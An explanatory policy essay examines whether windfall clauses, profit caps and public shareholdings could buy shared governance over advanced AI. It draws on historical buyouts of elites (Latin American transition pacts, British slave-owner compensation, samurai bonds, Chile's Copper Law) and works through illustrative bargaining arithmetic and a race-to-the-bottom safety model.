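# Windfall clauses, profit caps and public shareholdings as the price of shared control over AI

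## The proposed bargain: profits in exchange for shared control

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. If these systems come to do most of the work people are now paid to do, the companies' owners could collect a very large part of the world's income, and whoever directs the systems could hold a great deal of power. Societies usually share out such fortunes through taxation. Since 2014, several researchers have explored setting the division in advance instead, by contract or through share ownership.

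The proposals use three main instruments. A windfall clause is a firm's binding promise, made in advance, to give away part of any extremely large profits it earns from AI. A profit cap limits the total return an investor may receive and sends any excess to another body. A public shareholding is a stake in an AI company that a government or public fund holds on behalf of citizens.

Windfall clauses, profit caps and public shareholdings all move money, but they may not change who holds power. The controller of advanced AI, meaning the people or firm able to decide what the most capable systems do, could pay out billions every year and still decide alone. Under shared governance, others would also have binding power over decisions about advanced AI. The bargain rests on the hope that money and power can be traded for each other. The best-studied model for such a trade comes from dictatorships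 that negotiated their own end.

### How rulers have negotiated their way out

In August 1984, Uruguay's military junta and representatives of three political parties met at a naval club in Montevideo and secretly agreed on terms for the country's return to democracy. Political scientists use the word "pact" for deals like this, in which holders of power give some of it up in return for guarantees. *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (O'Donnell and Schmitter, 1986), a classic account that draws on cases from Latin America and southern Europe, defines a pact as an explicit but not always public agreement in which a small group of actors rewrites the rules for exercising power and guarantees the "vital interests" of everyone who joins. Each side keeps some ability to hurt the other but agrees not to use it.

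When an army is leaving government, the bargain is roughly that the leading general restores basic individual rights and tolerates some public argument over policy. In return, respected civilians and moderate opponents promise to avoid violence and disruption, to be patient about taking office, and not to seek the punishment of officers for what they did while in power.

Property got similar protection. In every earlier transition to democracy that O'Donnell and Schmitter knew of, the property rights of the owning class were off limits, and so were the existence, assets and hierarchy of the armed forces. They compare the process to a chess game in which one player's king can never be captured. The left might win pawns and even a rook (a larger public sector, the great estates, perhaps the banks), but if it threatened the king, the army could still kick over the board.

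A handful of established groups makes such pacts, limits what voters can change and keeps outsiders away from the decisions, so a country moves toward democracy by undemocratic means. The pacts in Venezuela and Colombia had heavy social costs. But all the earlier Latin American democracies without a pact, except Costa Rica's, fell back into authoritarian rule, with social costs that were as bad or worse. There are few cases, and O'Donnell and Schmitter call pacts desirable where they are possible but do not claim that a transition needs one.

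For AI, the most useful part of their account concerns when a pact is possible. The parties have to need each other, and neither can be in a position to impose what it wants. Some rulers, like Argentina's generals in 1982, were so discredited that they had little left to negotiate with. Others had enough cohesion and resources to dictate the new rules, and their opponents could accept them or stay outside. A controller of advanced AI might end up in that stronger position, depending on what the rest of society could still offer or withhold.

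### What ordinary people had to bargain with

Leverage is the ability to make someone worse off for refusing a demand. Most people have never owned much or commanded anyone, and their leverage came from being needed by those who did. An employer needs workers, who can strike. A government needs the taxes those workers pay, which gives it some reason to keep them healthy, schooled and reasonably content. An army needs recruits. Even a dictator needs police who will fire on a crowd when ordered and clerks who will turn up for work.

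Advanced AI could weaken each of these. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) considers machines cheap and capable enough to replace almost all human labour, including research. Income would then shift from wages toward capital, whose ownership is much more concentrated. The paper adds that automated security and surveillance would make it easier for a regime to survive without support from the public or even wider elites, and so to keep more of the national output for itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which a dictator builds a military and police force of drones and robots that follow orders with total loyalty and suppress any uprising.

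The loss of leverage could also come slowly and without a dictator. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) note that rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, need little tax from their citizens and become less responsive to them. They argue that the same might happen to a state whose administration, security and courts no longer depend on human participation, even if its oversight boards and democratic institutions remained. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) similarly argues that a government that taxes AI capital instead of workers loses its incentive to look after workers, so a law to protect them has to be passed before that happens.

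This is an argument by analogy, since no state yet runs without its people's labour. The *Position* paper wrongly groups Saudi Arabia and Oman with Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are well-off, and their rulers have spent oil money on public jobs, subsidies and services, but their citizens have little say in who governs. This makes them better examples here than a poor oil state would be, because they show that citizens can share in a country's income without sharing political power.

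### Two directions of payment

The payment could go in either direction. The firm could pay the public part of its profits and keep deciding what its systems do, so that citizens receive an income instead of the vote they might have asked for. Alternatively, everyone else could guarantee the controller a protected share of the profits in exchange for accepting shared governance. This second deal is modelled on the generals' pacts, with dividends in place of amnesty.

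Company law already allows income rights, which entitle their holder to receive money from a company, to be separated from control rights, which entitle their holder to decide or block what the company does. An ordinary share carries both, but a company can also issue shares that pay dividends and carry no vote. Suppose an AI company has 100 shares that all earn the same dividend, but only 50 of them carry a vote. If the company pays out $100 million, a public fund that owns the 50 non-voting shares receives $50 million but cannot block any decision. A founder who owns 26 of the voting shares receives $26 million and wins every ballot decided by a simple majority.

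If the two swap holdings, the founder's dividend nearly doubles to $50 million and the public fund's income falls to $26 million, but the fund then has the majority of the votes and the founder has none.

Handing over control of an AI system may be harder than this. Shareholders elect directors, but somebody else gives the system its instructions. In a 2019 talk, Cullen O'Keefe, who led the research on the windfall clause, asked who inside a corporation has the authority to tell a highly capable AI what to do. The fund's 26 votes amount to shared governance only if whoever gives the instructions answers to the board.

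The three instruments fit these directions unevenly. A windfall clause on its own pays the public but leaves every decision with the firm. A profit cap could work in either direction. It takes from investors any profit above the cap, but it also sets a sum they may keep, which a controller could accept in exchange for giving up sole control. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, adopted a cap in 2019. As O'Keefe described it that year, all profits above a certain level would go to the nonprofit that governed the company, so the same body would, at least on paper, have both the surplus and the authority. The effect of a public shareholding, the form that several proposals of 2026 take, depends on its voting rights. Shares without votes bring the public an income. A voting majority also gives the public control rights, and whatever stock the former controller keeps then serves as its protected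 share of the profits.

### From a moral principle to a contract

The windfall clause started as an illustration in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. To show that this left room for commerce, Bostrom imagined a firm that pays its shareholders as usual up to a ceiling of, say, a trillion dollars of profit a year, and divides anything above it evenly among all human beings. Signing would cost a firm almost nothing, since hardly any could expect to reach the ceiling. States could make a similar promise about any output above, for instance, 90 percent of the world total. Bostrom saw all this as a voluntary moral commitment at first, which laws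 and treaties might later adopt. The *Windfall Clause* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, credits the book with first proposing the idea.

In a paper whose first version dates from 2016, Bostrom and colleagues gave reasons for sharing the gains from advanced AI. The first is fairness. If advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of it shares the risk, so she should also share the benefit if things go well. The second is insurance. Nobody yet knows who will build the decisive systems, and for most people a second fortune is worth much less than the first, so most would gain from agreeing beforehand to share the winnings. The paper extends this reasoning to power, arguing that most people would prefer certain control over their own life to a 10 percent chance of ruling ten lives and a 90 percent chance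 of ruling none. This last argument, which doesn't depend on income, comes closest to a case for shared governance.

Bostrom and colleagues also imagine an economy so large that 5 percent of its output would give every person alive $40,000 a year. That would require world output of 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, depending on how it is measured. Past some point, they suggest, it might hardly matter whether an extremely rich state gives away 0.1 percent or 10 percent, as long as it gives something.

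Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the idea into a draft contract. They presented it in a short conference paper, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), and then in a full report of the same title in January 2020 (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). They replaced the trillion-dollar ceiling with a share of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, and set the threshold for a windfall at about 1 percent of GWP. On the 2017 figure of $81 trillion, that is $810 billion, not far below the earlier ceiling. A firm's obligations would rise in steps as its profits grew. They also replaced the even division among all people with a "distributor", a separate body that signs the contract with the firm and spends or passes on the money for the general good.

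The proposed contract did not cover control of AI. O'Keefe said in the 2019 talk that one might reasonably think humanity should collectively control AI as capable as people are, but that the project concerned only the benefits. O'Keefe and colleagues expect signing to give the firm some security, because governments would be less inclined to expropriate or excessively tax a company that has promised the public a share. Outgoing generals and landowners wanted much the same assurance, but they had to give up some power to get it.

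### What the bargain depends on

Whether any of these instruments could support a pact depends partly on whether a guaranteed income can replace the public's leverage. O'Keefe and colleagues give some reason for hope in their 2020 report, arguing that people whose standard of living is maintained by windfall payments are less likely to do something destabilising, and that the payments would remove one source of popular pressure for drastic measures. They also warn that concentrated wealth can turn into concentrated political power. These two points are in tension because popular pressure is a large part of the public's bargaining power, and payments that reduce that pressure also weaken the public's position. A firm that makes payments to keep the public calm would have less reason to continue them once machines could keep order.

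It is also unclear whether anyone could enforce the guarantee. A firm might deliberately break its legal commitments, as the 2019 paper by O'Keefe and colleagues concedes, and the clause probably cannot solve that problem alone. This is a commitment problem, in which nobody believes a promise because the promiser will later gain by breaking it and nobody will be able to stop them. The generals had a safeguard because the army kept its guns after the deal. A public that has lost its leverage has nothing comparable to use against a firm that stops paying.

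A controller who really had given up control would also have to worry about whether the other side would keep its promises, and past pacts are not reassuring. According to *Democratic Consolidation*, a study from the Kellogg Institute at the University of Notre Dame, building a lasting democracy very often means abandoning or altering the arrangements that gave the old rulers their guarantees.

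## What a controller of advanced AI would accept as payment

A controller who agrees to share power risks others breaking the promise made in return, while one who refuses keeps everything for now but risks losing it to a rival company, a government or a determined public. Whether a deal is possible depends on how these risks compare.

### The lowest share worth taking

The comparison fits into one line. It is only an illustration, made up for this purpose, and comes from no published model. The controller accepts the pact when

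q × s × V ≥ p × (V + C)

V is the total profit from advanced AI, and s is the share of it that the controller keeps under the pact. q is the chance that the other side honours the pact, and p is the chance that the controller stays dominant after refusing it. C is the value the controller places on control itself, in the same monetary units as V. The left side is the controller's expected payoff from the pact, and the right side is the expected payoff from refusing. The controller gets nothing if the other side breaks the pact, or if the controller refuses and then loses dominance.

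Suppose the profit is 100 and the controller thinks there is a 90 percent chance that others will keep their word. If the controller has a 50 percent chance of staying dominant and no interest in control for its own sake, refusing is worth 50, so they need about 56 percent of the profit to accept. If they also value control at 20, refusing is worth 60 and the required share rises to about 67 percent. If their chance of staying dominant is also 90 percent, refusing is worth 108 and they would need 120 percent of the profit, so no share is enough.

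The price therefore depends heavily on timing. A firm that has many rivals and gives itself a 10 percent chance of winning the race would settle for 11 percent of the profit, or 13 percent if it values control at 20. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a windfall clause is cheap to sign for the same reason. A pact over control would also be cheapest early in the race, but the firm that wins will find 11 percent a very poor bargain and want to renegotiate.

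The public also has a minimum it would accept. If the public gets whatever the controller doesn't, and a struggle destroys nothing, then in the first example the public can expect 50 with or without a deal at the controller's lowest price, so it gains no money by agreeing. In the second example it can expect only 40 from the deal, so it pays 10 for a say in how AI is used. Both sides can gain only if the deal does more than divide the money. For instance, it might avoid a struggle that would destroy part of the profit, or the public might value shared governance more than the controller values ruling alone.

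### When more money stops mattering

The calculation so far leaves out that most people value a second fortune much less than the first. If satisfaction rises with the square root of money, for example, four times the money brings only twice the satisfaction. For a controller who places no value on control, the condition becomes q × √(sV) ≥ p × √V, and the lowest acceptable share is (p/q)². With an even chance of staying dominant, that share is about 31 percent instead of 56, because such a controller will give up much of the prize for better odds of keeping some of it.

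The table shows the lowest share a controller would accept when the profit is 100 and the chance that others honour the pact is 90 percent.

| Chance of staying dominant after refusing | No value placed on control | Control valued at 20 | No value placed on control, square-root satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 13% | 1% |
| 50% | 56% | 67% | 31% |
| 90% | 100% | 120% | 100% |

The discount disappears in the bottom row, where a deal would be most valuable to everyone else, because signing would not reduce the risk for a controller who trusts their own strength as much as they trust the pact.

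The discount also shrinks for people who are already rich. The 31 percent figure applies to a controller who would have nothing left after losing. If the controller has another 100 in safe assets that nobody can take, losing would not ruin them, and the price rises back to about 51 percent. Founders and large investors in AI companies may well be in that position.

Diminishing returns can even make a strong controller harder to buy, because the less an extra billion matters to someone, the more weight they can give to things money doesn't provide. Suppose control adds a fifth to the satisfaction of owning the entire profit. With the square-root curve and a 90 percent chance of staying dominant, the price is then 144 percent, up from 120.

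### Whether people who want power can be paid

What somebody would accept for giving up control depends largely on why they value it. Dictators often value it largely for safety. *Dealing with Dictators*, by the political scientists Albertus and Menaldo (2014), argues that rulers who refuse offers of asylum can be acting rationally, because their opponents have strong reasons to promise them safety and then break the promise once in power. Muammar Gaddafi turned down such offers, and Libyans killed him in 2011. A believable guarantee of safety would give a ruler like that much of what control provides, so he would accept less in exchange for giving it up.

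This kind of payment would probably matter less to the head of an AI company, who can usually retire in safety and comfort. It might matter more if the company had broken serious laws while becoming dominant.

Other people may want control because they expect rivals to use AI badly. Dividends wouldn't ease that worry, but rules that bind every future controller might, so part of what they receive for sharing control would be policy. If someone simply wants to decide for others, it is hard to see what they would accept instead, except more power of the same kind.

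People within the same company would also require different payments. All shareholders collect profits, but only the few who direct the systems enjoy control. Suppose a founder owns 5 percent of the shares, has an even chance of staying in charge and personally values control at 20. The founder's dividends on the full profit of 100 would be only 5, while refusing to share control is worth 12.5. To persuade the founder through dividends alone, the company would have to keep 278 percent of the profit. Shareholders with no interest in control would accept 56 percent. They might outvote the founder if the founder's shares carry few enough votes, or the other side might pay the founder separately.

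A payment large enough to persuade a controller to share control could also give back some of the influence it was meant to buy. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that concentrated wealth can become political power. That risk is considerable here, because someone who gives up formal control but keeps two-thirds of an enormous profit can spend it on lobbying, media and election campaigns. This prospect would make the offer more attractive to the controller but should make it less attractive to everyone else.

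### Buying out Britain's slave owners

Governments have bought out powerful groups before, and the British abolition of slavery is a well-documented case. In 1823 the pro-slavery lobby in Parliament, known as the West India Interest, was so strong that abolitionists asked only for gradual change. *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (Baker, 2024) describes how the lobby became much weaker over the next ten years. Around 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica rose up in the winter of 1831–32. Reports of the brutal response led to calls in the House of Commons for immediate emancipation, to prevent more bloodshed and civil war in the colonies. Parliamentary reform then removed most of the "rotten boroughs" where planters had placed their allies, and the 1832 election brought in over 200 members pledged to support immediate abolition.

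Britain's Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 paid slave owners £20 million, equal to 40 percent of government spending that year. It freed children under six at once but forced adults to keep working for their former owners without pay for up to six years, in what was called apprenticeship. In return, the owners gave up their legal claim to more than 800,000 people, who received no compensation.

The British state took out a loan to pay slavery compensation (Full Fact, *This is what we know about the government loan*), and the Bank of England paid the claims. Anson and Bennett (2022), in *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43*, call the money part of the compromise that helped to secure abolition.

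In terms of the condition above, the owners' chance of holding out had fallen, and their chance of being paid the money was high. Apprenticeship, the part of the payment they had to collect over time, was less secure. It ended in August 1838, about two years before its six-year term was up.

It is less clear that Britain had to pay so much. Viscount Howick, a junior minister at the Colonial Office, had rejected the slave owners' claims and drafted his own emancipation plan. The government adopted a new plan only after Howick resigned and Edward Smith-Stanley became Colonial Secretary in 1833. A weakened group can apparently get more than the least it would accept if the other side agrees that it has a right to compensation. Shareholders in an AI company would have a similar advantage, and their moral claim would be much stronger.

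### The samurai's bonds

Unlike the slave owners, who had influence over the British government, Japan's samurai ruled their country themselves, from 1603 until 1867. This hereditary warrior class, about 5 percent of the population, lost its monopoly on political and military power in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, when a new central government took over. The samurai kept their hereditary stipends for several years. In 1873 and 1874 the government let them exchange the stipends for cash and bonds, and in 1876 it made the exchange compulsory.

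Basco and Tang, in *Japanese Credit Supply and Growth*, value the bonds issued in the 1876 conversion at 174 million yen. The annual loss for some former samurai was as much as three-quarters of their old stipend. Only the government that had just cut the stipends guaranteed the bonds.

*The Samurai Bond* (Basco and Tang, 2018) connects the conversion with a wave of samurai riots that culminated in the Seinan (or Satsuma) Rebellion of 1877. The government's new conscript army defeated the rebellion.

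The samurai had given up their power eight years before they learned what they would finally be paid, and by then they had little left to bargain with. The threat behind the 1876 offer came entirely from the government, which had found other people to fight for it and could impose its terms even on trained warriors. The bonds may have given their holders some reason to stay loyal, since a successful revolt could have made the bonds worthless, but they didn't prevent the rebellion.

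A controller of advanced AI could reasonably conclude from the samurai's case that they should never hand over power before settling the payment. The case should also worry the public about the opposite bargain, in which citizens accept an income and leave control with the firm, because the samurai's stipends were also an income from a state that no longer needed them.

### The copper money of Chile's armed forces

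Chile's generals had more bargaining power when they left government. The dictator Augusto Pinochet lost a plebiscite in 1988 and handed power to an elected president in 1990, but remained commander of the army until 1998. The armed forces also kept a protected income. Under the Copper Law, the state mining company Codelco handed over 10 percent of its copper export revenue to pay for weapons and their maintenance. According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, this came to roughly a quarter of military spending. The law dated from 1958 and the 10 percent rate from 1973, and the transition left both in place.

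The full text remained secret until the government published it in Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 20.977* (2016). If the copper money came to less than $180 million in a year, the treasury had to make up the difference. That floor rose with American wholesale prices from 1987. The money went in equal parts into secret accounts for the army, navy and air force, and did not appear in the nation's general accounts. Codelco owed a share of its export revenue, not its profit, so it had to pay even in a bad year.

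Other rules protected the deal itself. As Albertus and Menaldo describe in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018), the military's budget could not fall below the previous year's level after inflation, and changing the laws on the armed forces required a four-sevenths majority in both houses of Congress. The old regime had also appointed some of the senators. An unusual electoral system helped its political allies, who won nearly 48 percent of the lower house seats in 2001 with 39 percent of the vote. The army could also still intervene.

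So the generals gave up the presidency and day-to-day government but kept an income, their weapons and considerable blocking power. The arrangement lasted almost three decades under democracy. Congress voted to abolish the Copper Law in July 2019 (Sherwood 2019, *Chilean lawmakers abolish law requiring Codelco to finance military*). SIPRI attributes the change to growing civilian authority, a corruption scandal over army purchases and the strain on Codelco's finances. The copper levy was still to continue in full until 2028 and end in 2032, although the money now goes into the ordinary budget. A new fund for military equipment has its own guaranteed minimum, based on average spending over six years.

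Chile's officers did far better than the samurai, and the most obvious difference is that the officers could still defend what they had been promised. But they received the money on top of the political power they kept, not in exchange for leaving politics.

### Guarantees that come with a veto

Chile's transition fits a common pattern. Albertus and Menaldo count 122 transitions from dictatorship to democracy between 1800 and 2006. In 80 of them, or 66 percent, the new democracy began under a constitution inherited from an authoritarian regime. *A theory of elite-biased democracies*, which models how such transitions can come about, likewise finds them much more common than transitions in which the majority sets the new rules.

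These constitutions protect former rulers through measures such as appointed legislators, military vetoes, property guarantees and bans on retroactive punishment. Many of the constitutions last a long time. Of the 80 democracies, 26 eventually annulled the one they inherited, while in 36 cases it was never amended. Major reforms that weakened the old elite typically came after its leading members had died.

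The protection seems to work for the rulers themselves. In the 2014 paper, Albertus and Menaldo check whether the last dictator before each of 113 transitions between 1875 and 2004 faced exile, prison or death within a year of leaving office. This happened to 5 of 54 dictators (9 percent) where the democracy inherited the dictatorship's constitution, and to 14 of 59 (24 percent) where it did not. The difference remains after they account for civil war, national income, the dictator's time in office and several other factors. The book codes some constitutions differently and puts the reduction in the likelihood of punishment at 25 percent.

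Strong dictators may be better both at imposing constitutions and at escaping punishment, which could explain why the two go together. To test this, Albertus and Menaldo use two features of a country that should make it easier to impose a constitution: how long it has had an organised state, and whether its legislature had real power before the transition. They estimate the effect of inherited constitutions using only the variation that these features predict, and the result holds. The method works only if neither feature protects former dictators in some other way, which is debatable because a working legislature could also leave a dictator with friends in powerful positions.

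The one-year limit keeps a leader's later behaviour from affecting the results, but it also excludes late punishment. Pinochet counts as unpunished, although British authorities detained him in London in 1998 and Chilean investigations were still under way when he died.

Constitutions inherited from the old regime appear to protect wealth as well as people. Using data from 1972 to 2008, Albertus and Menaldo (2013) found that democracy was linked to greater redistribution only where the old elite was politically weak during the transition. Redistribution was also greater where the new democracy wrote its own constitution.

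None of this is evidence that rulers will sell their power for money alone. The elites who did well kept enough power to defend their money, and a controller who studied their example would ask for both. Besides a protected share of the profits, the controller might want a veto over changes to the pact, or over any law that reduces the value of that share. A veto limited to those matters could still leave others with binding power over what the AI systems do, but a broader one would let the controller keep much of the power they were supposed to be selling.

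### Whether the public should make the offer

The best argument for paying a controller is that advanced AI could make money worth unusually little compared with power. Bostrom and colleagues imagined an economy at least 50 times as large as in 2017. If a controller took half of its output, everyone else would still share at least 25 times what the world produced in 2017. It would be reckless to risk a violent struggle, or permanent rule by one company, to save money that hardly anyone would miss. Britain's payment to slave owners was repugnant in itself, but it helped to end slavery in Britain's Caribbean colonies without the civil war that members of Parliament feared.

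The most serious objection is that the offer could speed up the dangerous concentration of power it is meant to avoid. The share a controller can demand rises with their chance of staying dominant. If developers expect the public to negotiate with whoever becomes dominant, each has a reason to become as hard to dislodge as possible before talks begin. A developer might do this by moving faster, keeping capabilities secret or making governments dependent on its systems.

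The offer might also no longer be affordable by the time it was needed. A controller who felt nearly certain of staying in charge would turn down even the entire profit if they valued control enough. Diminishing returns wouldn't help, because they reduce the payment people would accept only when those people see a serious risk of losing.

Both objections are weaker if the parties agree on terms early. A fixed share promised while several developers are still competing wouldn't grow with the winner's strength, so it wouldn't give anyone an extra reason to seek dominance. It would also be far cheaper, as the figures for a firm with a 10 percent chance of winning suggest. But the winner would still have a strong reason to break the agreement later, so an early pact saves money only if it can be enforced.

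## The windfall clause: what a firm would owe and why it might sign

The windfall clause is the most detailed proposal for getting firms to commit early, while several are still competing and none expects to lose much by agreeing. It covers only money, and if a firm pays in shares, O'Keefe and colleagues would make them non-voting. The clause still matters for the wider bargain, because a firm that won't promise part of a fortune it may never have is unlikely to agree to share control.

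### The formula

Each year, a firm that has signed the clause compares its pre-tax profit with gross world product (GWP). As with income tax, each bracket of profit has its own rate. The firm owes nothing on profit up to 0.1 percent of GWP, 1 percent of the part between 0.1 and 1 percent of GWP, 20 percent of the part between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent of anything above that.

O'Keefe and colleagues consider a signatory that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the OECD expects GWP to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm pays nothing on its first $268 billion. It pays 1 percent on the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion, and 20 percent on the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10 percent of its profit. Shared equally among 10 billion people, that would be about $49 each per year.

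The next table applies the same rates to the world economy of 2025, which produced roughly $117 trillion.

| Profit as a share of GWP | Profit | Amount owed | Share of profit owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $117 billion | nothing | 0% |
| 1% | $1.17 trillion | $10.5 billion | 0.9% |
| 2% | $2.34 trillion | $245 billion | 10% |
| 10% | $11.7 trillion | $2.1 trillion | 18% |
| 50% | $58.5 trillion | $25.5 trillion | 44% |

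Six aims guided the design, including these three. The rule should be transparent, so that outsiders can easily check whether the firm has paid. It should be sensitive to scale, so the brackets refer to GWP rather than a sum in dollars, because a profit that would be astonishing today might look modest after decades of fast growth. It should also be adequate, which the paper defines as raising enough money to help with the problems that AI causes.

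The 1 percent bracket serves a fourth aim, "pre-windfall commitment". A firm that has paid small sums for years is used to paying and would find it harder to argue later that it never intended a binding promise. The distributor can also practise spending the money while the stakes are low. The fifth aim, incentive alignment, requires that earning more always leaves the firm with more and that the total owed never jumps. Otherwise the firm would have a reason to hold its profits just below a threshold. The sixth aim is competitiveness. A signatory needs enough money left to reinvest, or rivals that had not signed could overtake it.

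Adequacy and competitiveness conflict, and the rates favor the firm. A company whose profits equaled half the world's output would give away 44 percent of them and still keep more than a quarter of that output. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the rates only as an illustration and expect a final version to look quite different.

### Who would owe money now

In 2020 Saudi Aramco, the state oil producer, was the only company with profits above 0.1 percent of gross world product (GWP). Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06 percent of GWP. The biggest technology firms have since passed the 0.1 percent threshold. Apple earned about $133 billion before tax in its 2025 financial year, so it would have owed around $160 million, roughly a tenth of one percent of its profit. Alphabet, Google's parent company, would have owed somewhat more than Apple, as it made $132 billion in 2025 even after tax. The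 20 percent rate would start at a profit of $1.17 trillion, almost nine times what Apple earned.

OpenAI was still losing money in late 2026, so it would owe nothing under a windfall clause. An AI developer can become very valuable well before it makes a profit. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reached a valuation close to $1 trillion in 2026 (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*).

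That is one argument for tying the clause to a company's market value instead. O'Keefe came to favour this option, as he explained in the Future of Life Institute interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020). A firm can shrink its reported profit by spending more, but it has much less reason to push down its own share price. However, it could owe money in a year when it has no profit to pay with. Paying in newly issued shares would avoid this problem but shrink the other shareholders' stakes.

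### Why signing looked cheap

A firm deciding in 2019 whether to promise $488 billion a year would have discounted that sum heavily, because it might never have to pay and any payment was decades away. O'Keefe and colleagues assume that the firm has a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, and that if it does, it owes $488.12 billion every year forever. They discount future money at 10 percent a year, about what internet software firms had to offer investors for their capital. On these assumptions, the promise has a present cost of $64.9 billion if the firm is certain to succeed, and $649 million after allowing for the 1 percent chance. By comparison, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million in the same 2010 dollars.

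The $64.9 billion contains a mistake. The printed formula multiplies each payment by 0.9 for every year of waiting, when a 10 percent discount rate means dividing by 1.1. The difference is small over one year but large over 41. At a 10 percent rate, an endless yearly payment D that starts t years from now has a present value of

11 × D ÷ 1.1^t

With D at $488.12 billion and t at 41, this is about $108 billion, or $98 billion if the first payment falls a year later, in 2061. Signing would therefore have cost about $1.1 billion, more than two and a half times Gilead's donations rather than one and a half times. That is still modest for a large technology company, so the mistake weakens the argument for 2019 only slightly.

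The argument depends much more on the other two inputs. If a firm has a 30 percent chance of reaching the same profit in five years, signing would cost it about $1 trillion, or roughly $900 billion if the first payment comes a year later. The $1 trillion figure is more than 900 times the corrected figure for 2019, because the better odds multiply the cost by 30 and the shorter wait multiplies it by another 31.

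Some forecasters in late 2026 expected the technology to arrive even sooner than that. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that November, the AI Futures Project estimated a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In a debate the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a later median date of 2040 for full automation. The chance that one particular firm will make $5 trillion a year should be a good deal lower than the chance that AI becomes this capable, because several firms could reach this level together and compete away most of their profits. But even a 3 percent chance within five years would make the promise cost about $100 billion.

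In this example, the clause always takes just under 10 percent of the windfall, however likely the windfall is, so its cost relative to the windfall has not risen since 2019. Signing cost little then because the windfall itself seemed to be worth little. A 1 percent chance of $5 trillion a year from 2060 had a present value of only about $11 billion.

The firms most willing to sign will tend to be the ones least likely to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a firm's signature should count as evidence against its chances of a windfall. They also suggest that firms with better prospects might promise less. Taken literally, that would reduce the promised payments to a tiny share of profits. To keep the cost of signing at $1.1 billion, a firm with a 30 percent chance of success in five years could promise only about $530 million a year out of a profit of $5 trillion.

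### What the firm gets in return

A company needs a reason to take on even a small expected cost. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that customers would think better of a company that signed, and that it might have an easier time hiring. AI researchers are scarce, and some have protested against their employers' projects. One study they cite found that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than firms with a poor one, but that figure may not apply to an industry that offers very high pay to compete for a few specialists.

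The third benefit is protection from expropriation and heavy taxes, which may matter most to a company operating abroad if its promise covers the host country's citizens. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, for example, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, had made huge profits from the uranium used in the atomic bomb and feared criticism and nationalisation. So in 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

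AI companies may have the same motive today. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that insurance against regulation may be one reason Anthropic and OpenAI are discussing giving the public a stake.

All these benefits start when the firm signs, while the payments come much later, if at all. That makes signing attractive, but it also means the firm has already had most of the benefits by the time large payments are due. A company that earns several percent of world output with AI that does its own research will care less about recruitment, and perhaps less about what governments think of it.

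### How a clause could make a race safer

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives a reason to sign that doesn't depend on reputation. If the winner of an AI race takes everything, each firm is tempted to cut corners on safety. A promise to give away much of the prize makes winning less important, so every firm has less reason to cut corners. The paper adds a windfall clause to a model of AI races that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016.

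Each firm in the model has a capability, between 0 and a maximum μ, that measures how fast it could develop powerful AI if it ignored safety. It then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, each loser gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how bad a rival's victory seems compared with a disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, losing is half as bad as a disaster.

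Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without letting the rival overtake. To draw level, the rival would have to be 0.2 less safe than the leader. If the leader's safety is s and the enmity between the firms is e, the rival gets s − 0.2 by cutting safety that far and winning, and (1 − e) × s by accepting defeat. These are equal when s is 0.2 ÷ e, so with an enmity of 0.5 the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60 percent risk of disaster. At the same enmity, a leader who is ahead by 0.5 or more can be completely safe.

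In the paper's main example (n = 2, μ = 2, e = 0.5), each firm's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The winner's average safety level is about 0.77. Before the race, each firm has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is half of 0.77 plus half of 0.5 × 0.77, or about 0.58.

The clause adds a pledged share, τ, which is the part of the prize the winner gives away. It also adds "donation enmity", which measures how bad a firm finds it to see that money go to good causes, again compared with a disaster. A winner who avoids disaster now gets 1 − τ × (donation enmity). The losers gain too, since they value the donations, and the gap between winning and losing shrinks from e to (1 − τ) × e.

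If the firms pledge everything, that gap disappears. No firm has a reason to race, so each chooses full safety and gets 1 minus its donation enmity, whoever wins. This is better than 0.58 as long as donation enmity is below about 0.42. Both firms can then gain by promising away the whole prize, because they no longer run a 23 percent risk of disaster.

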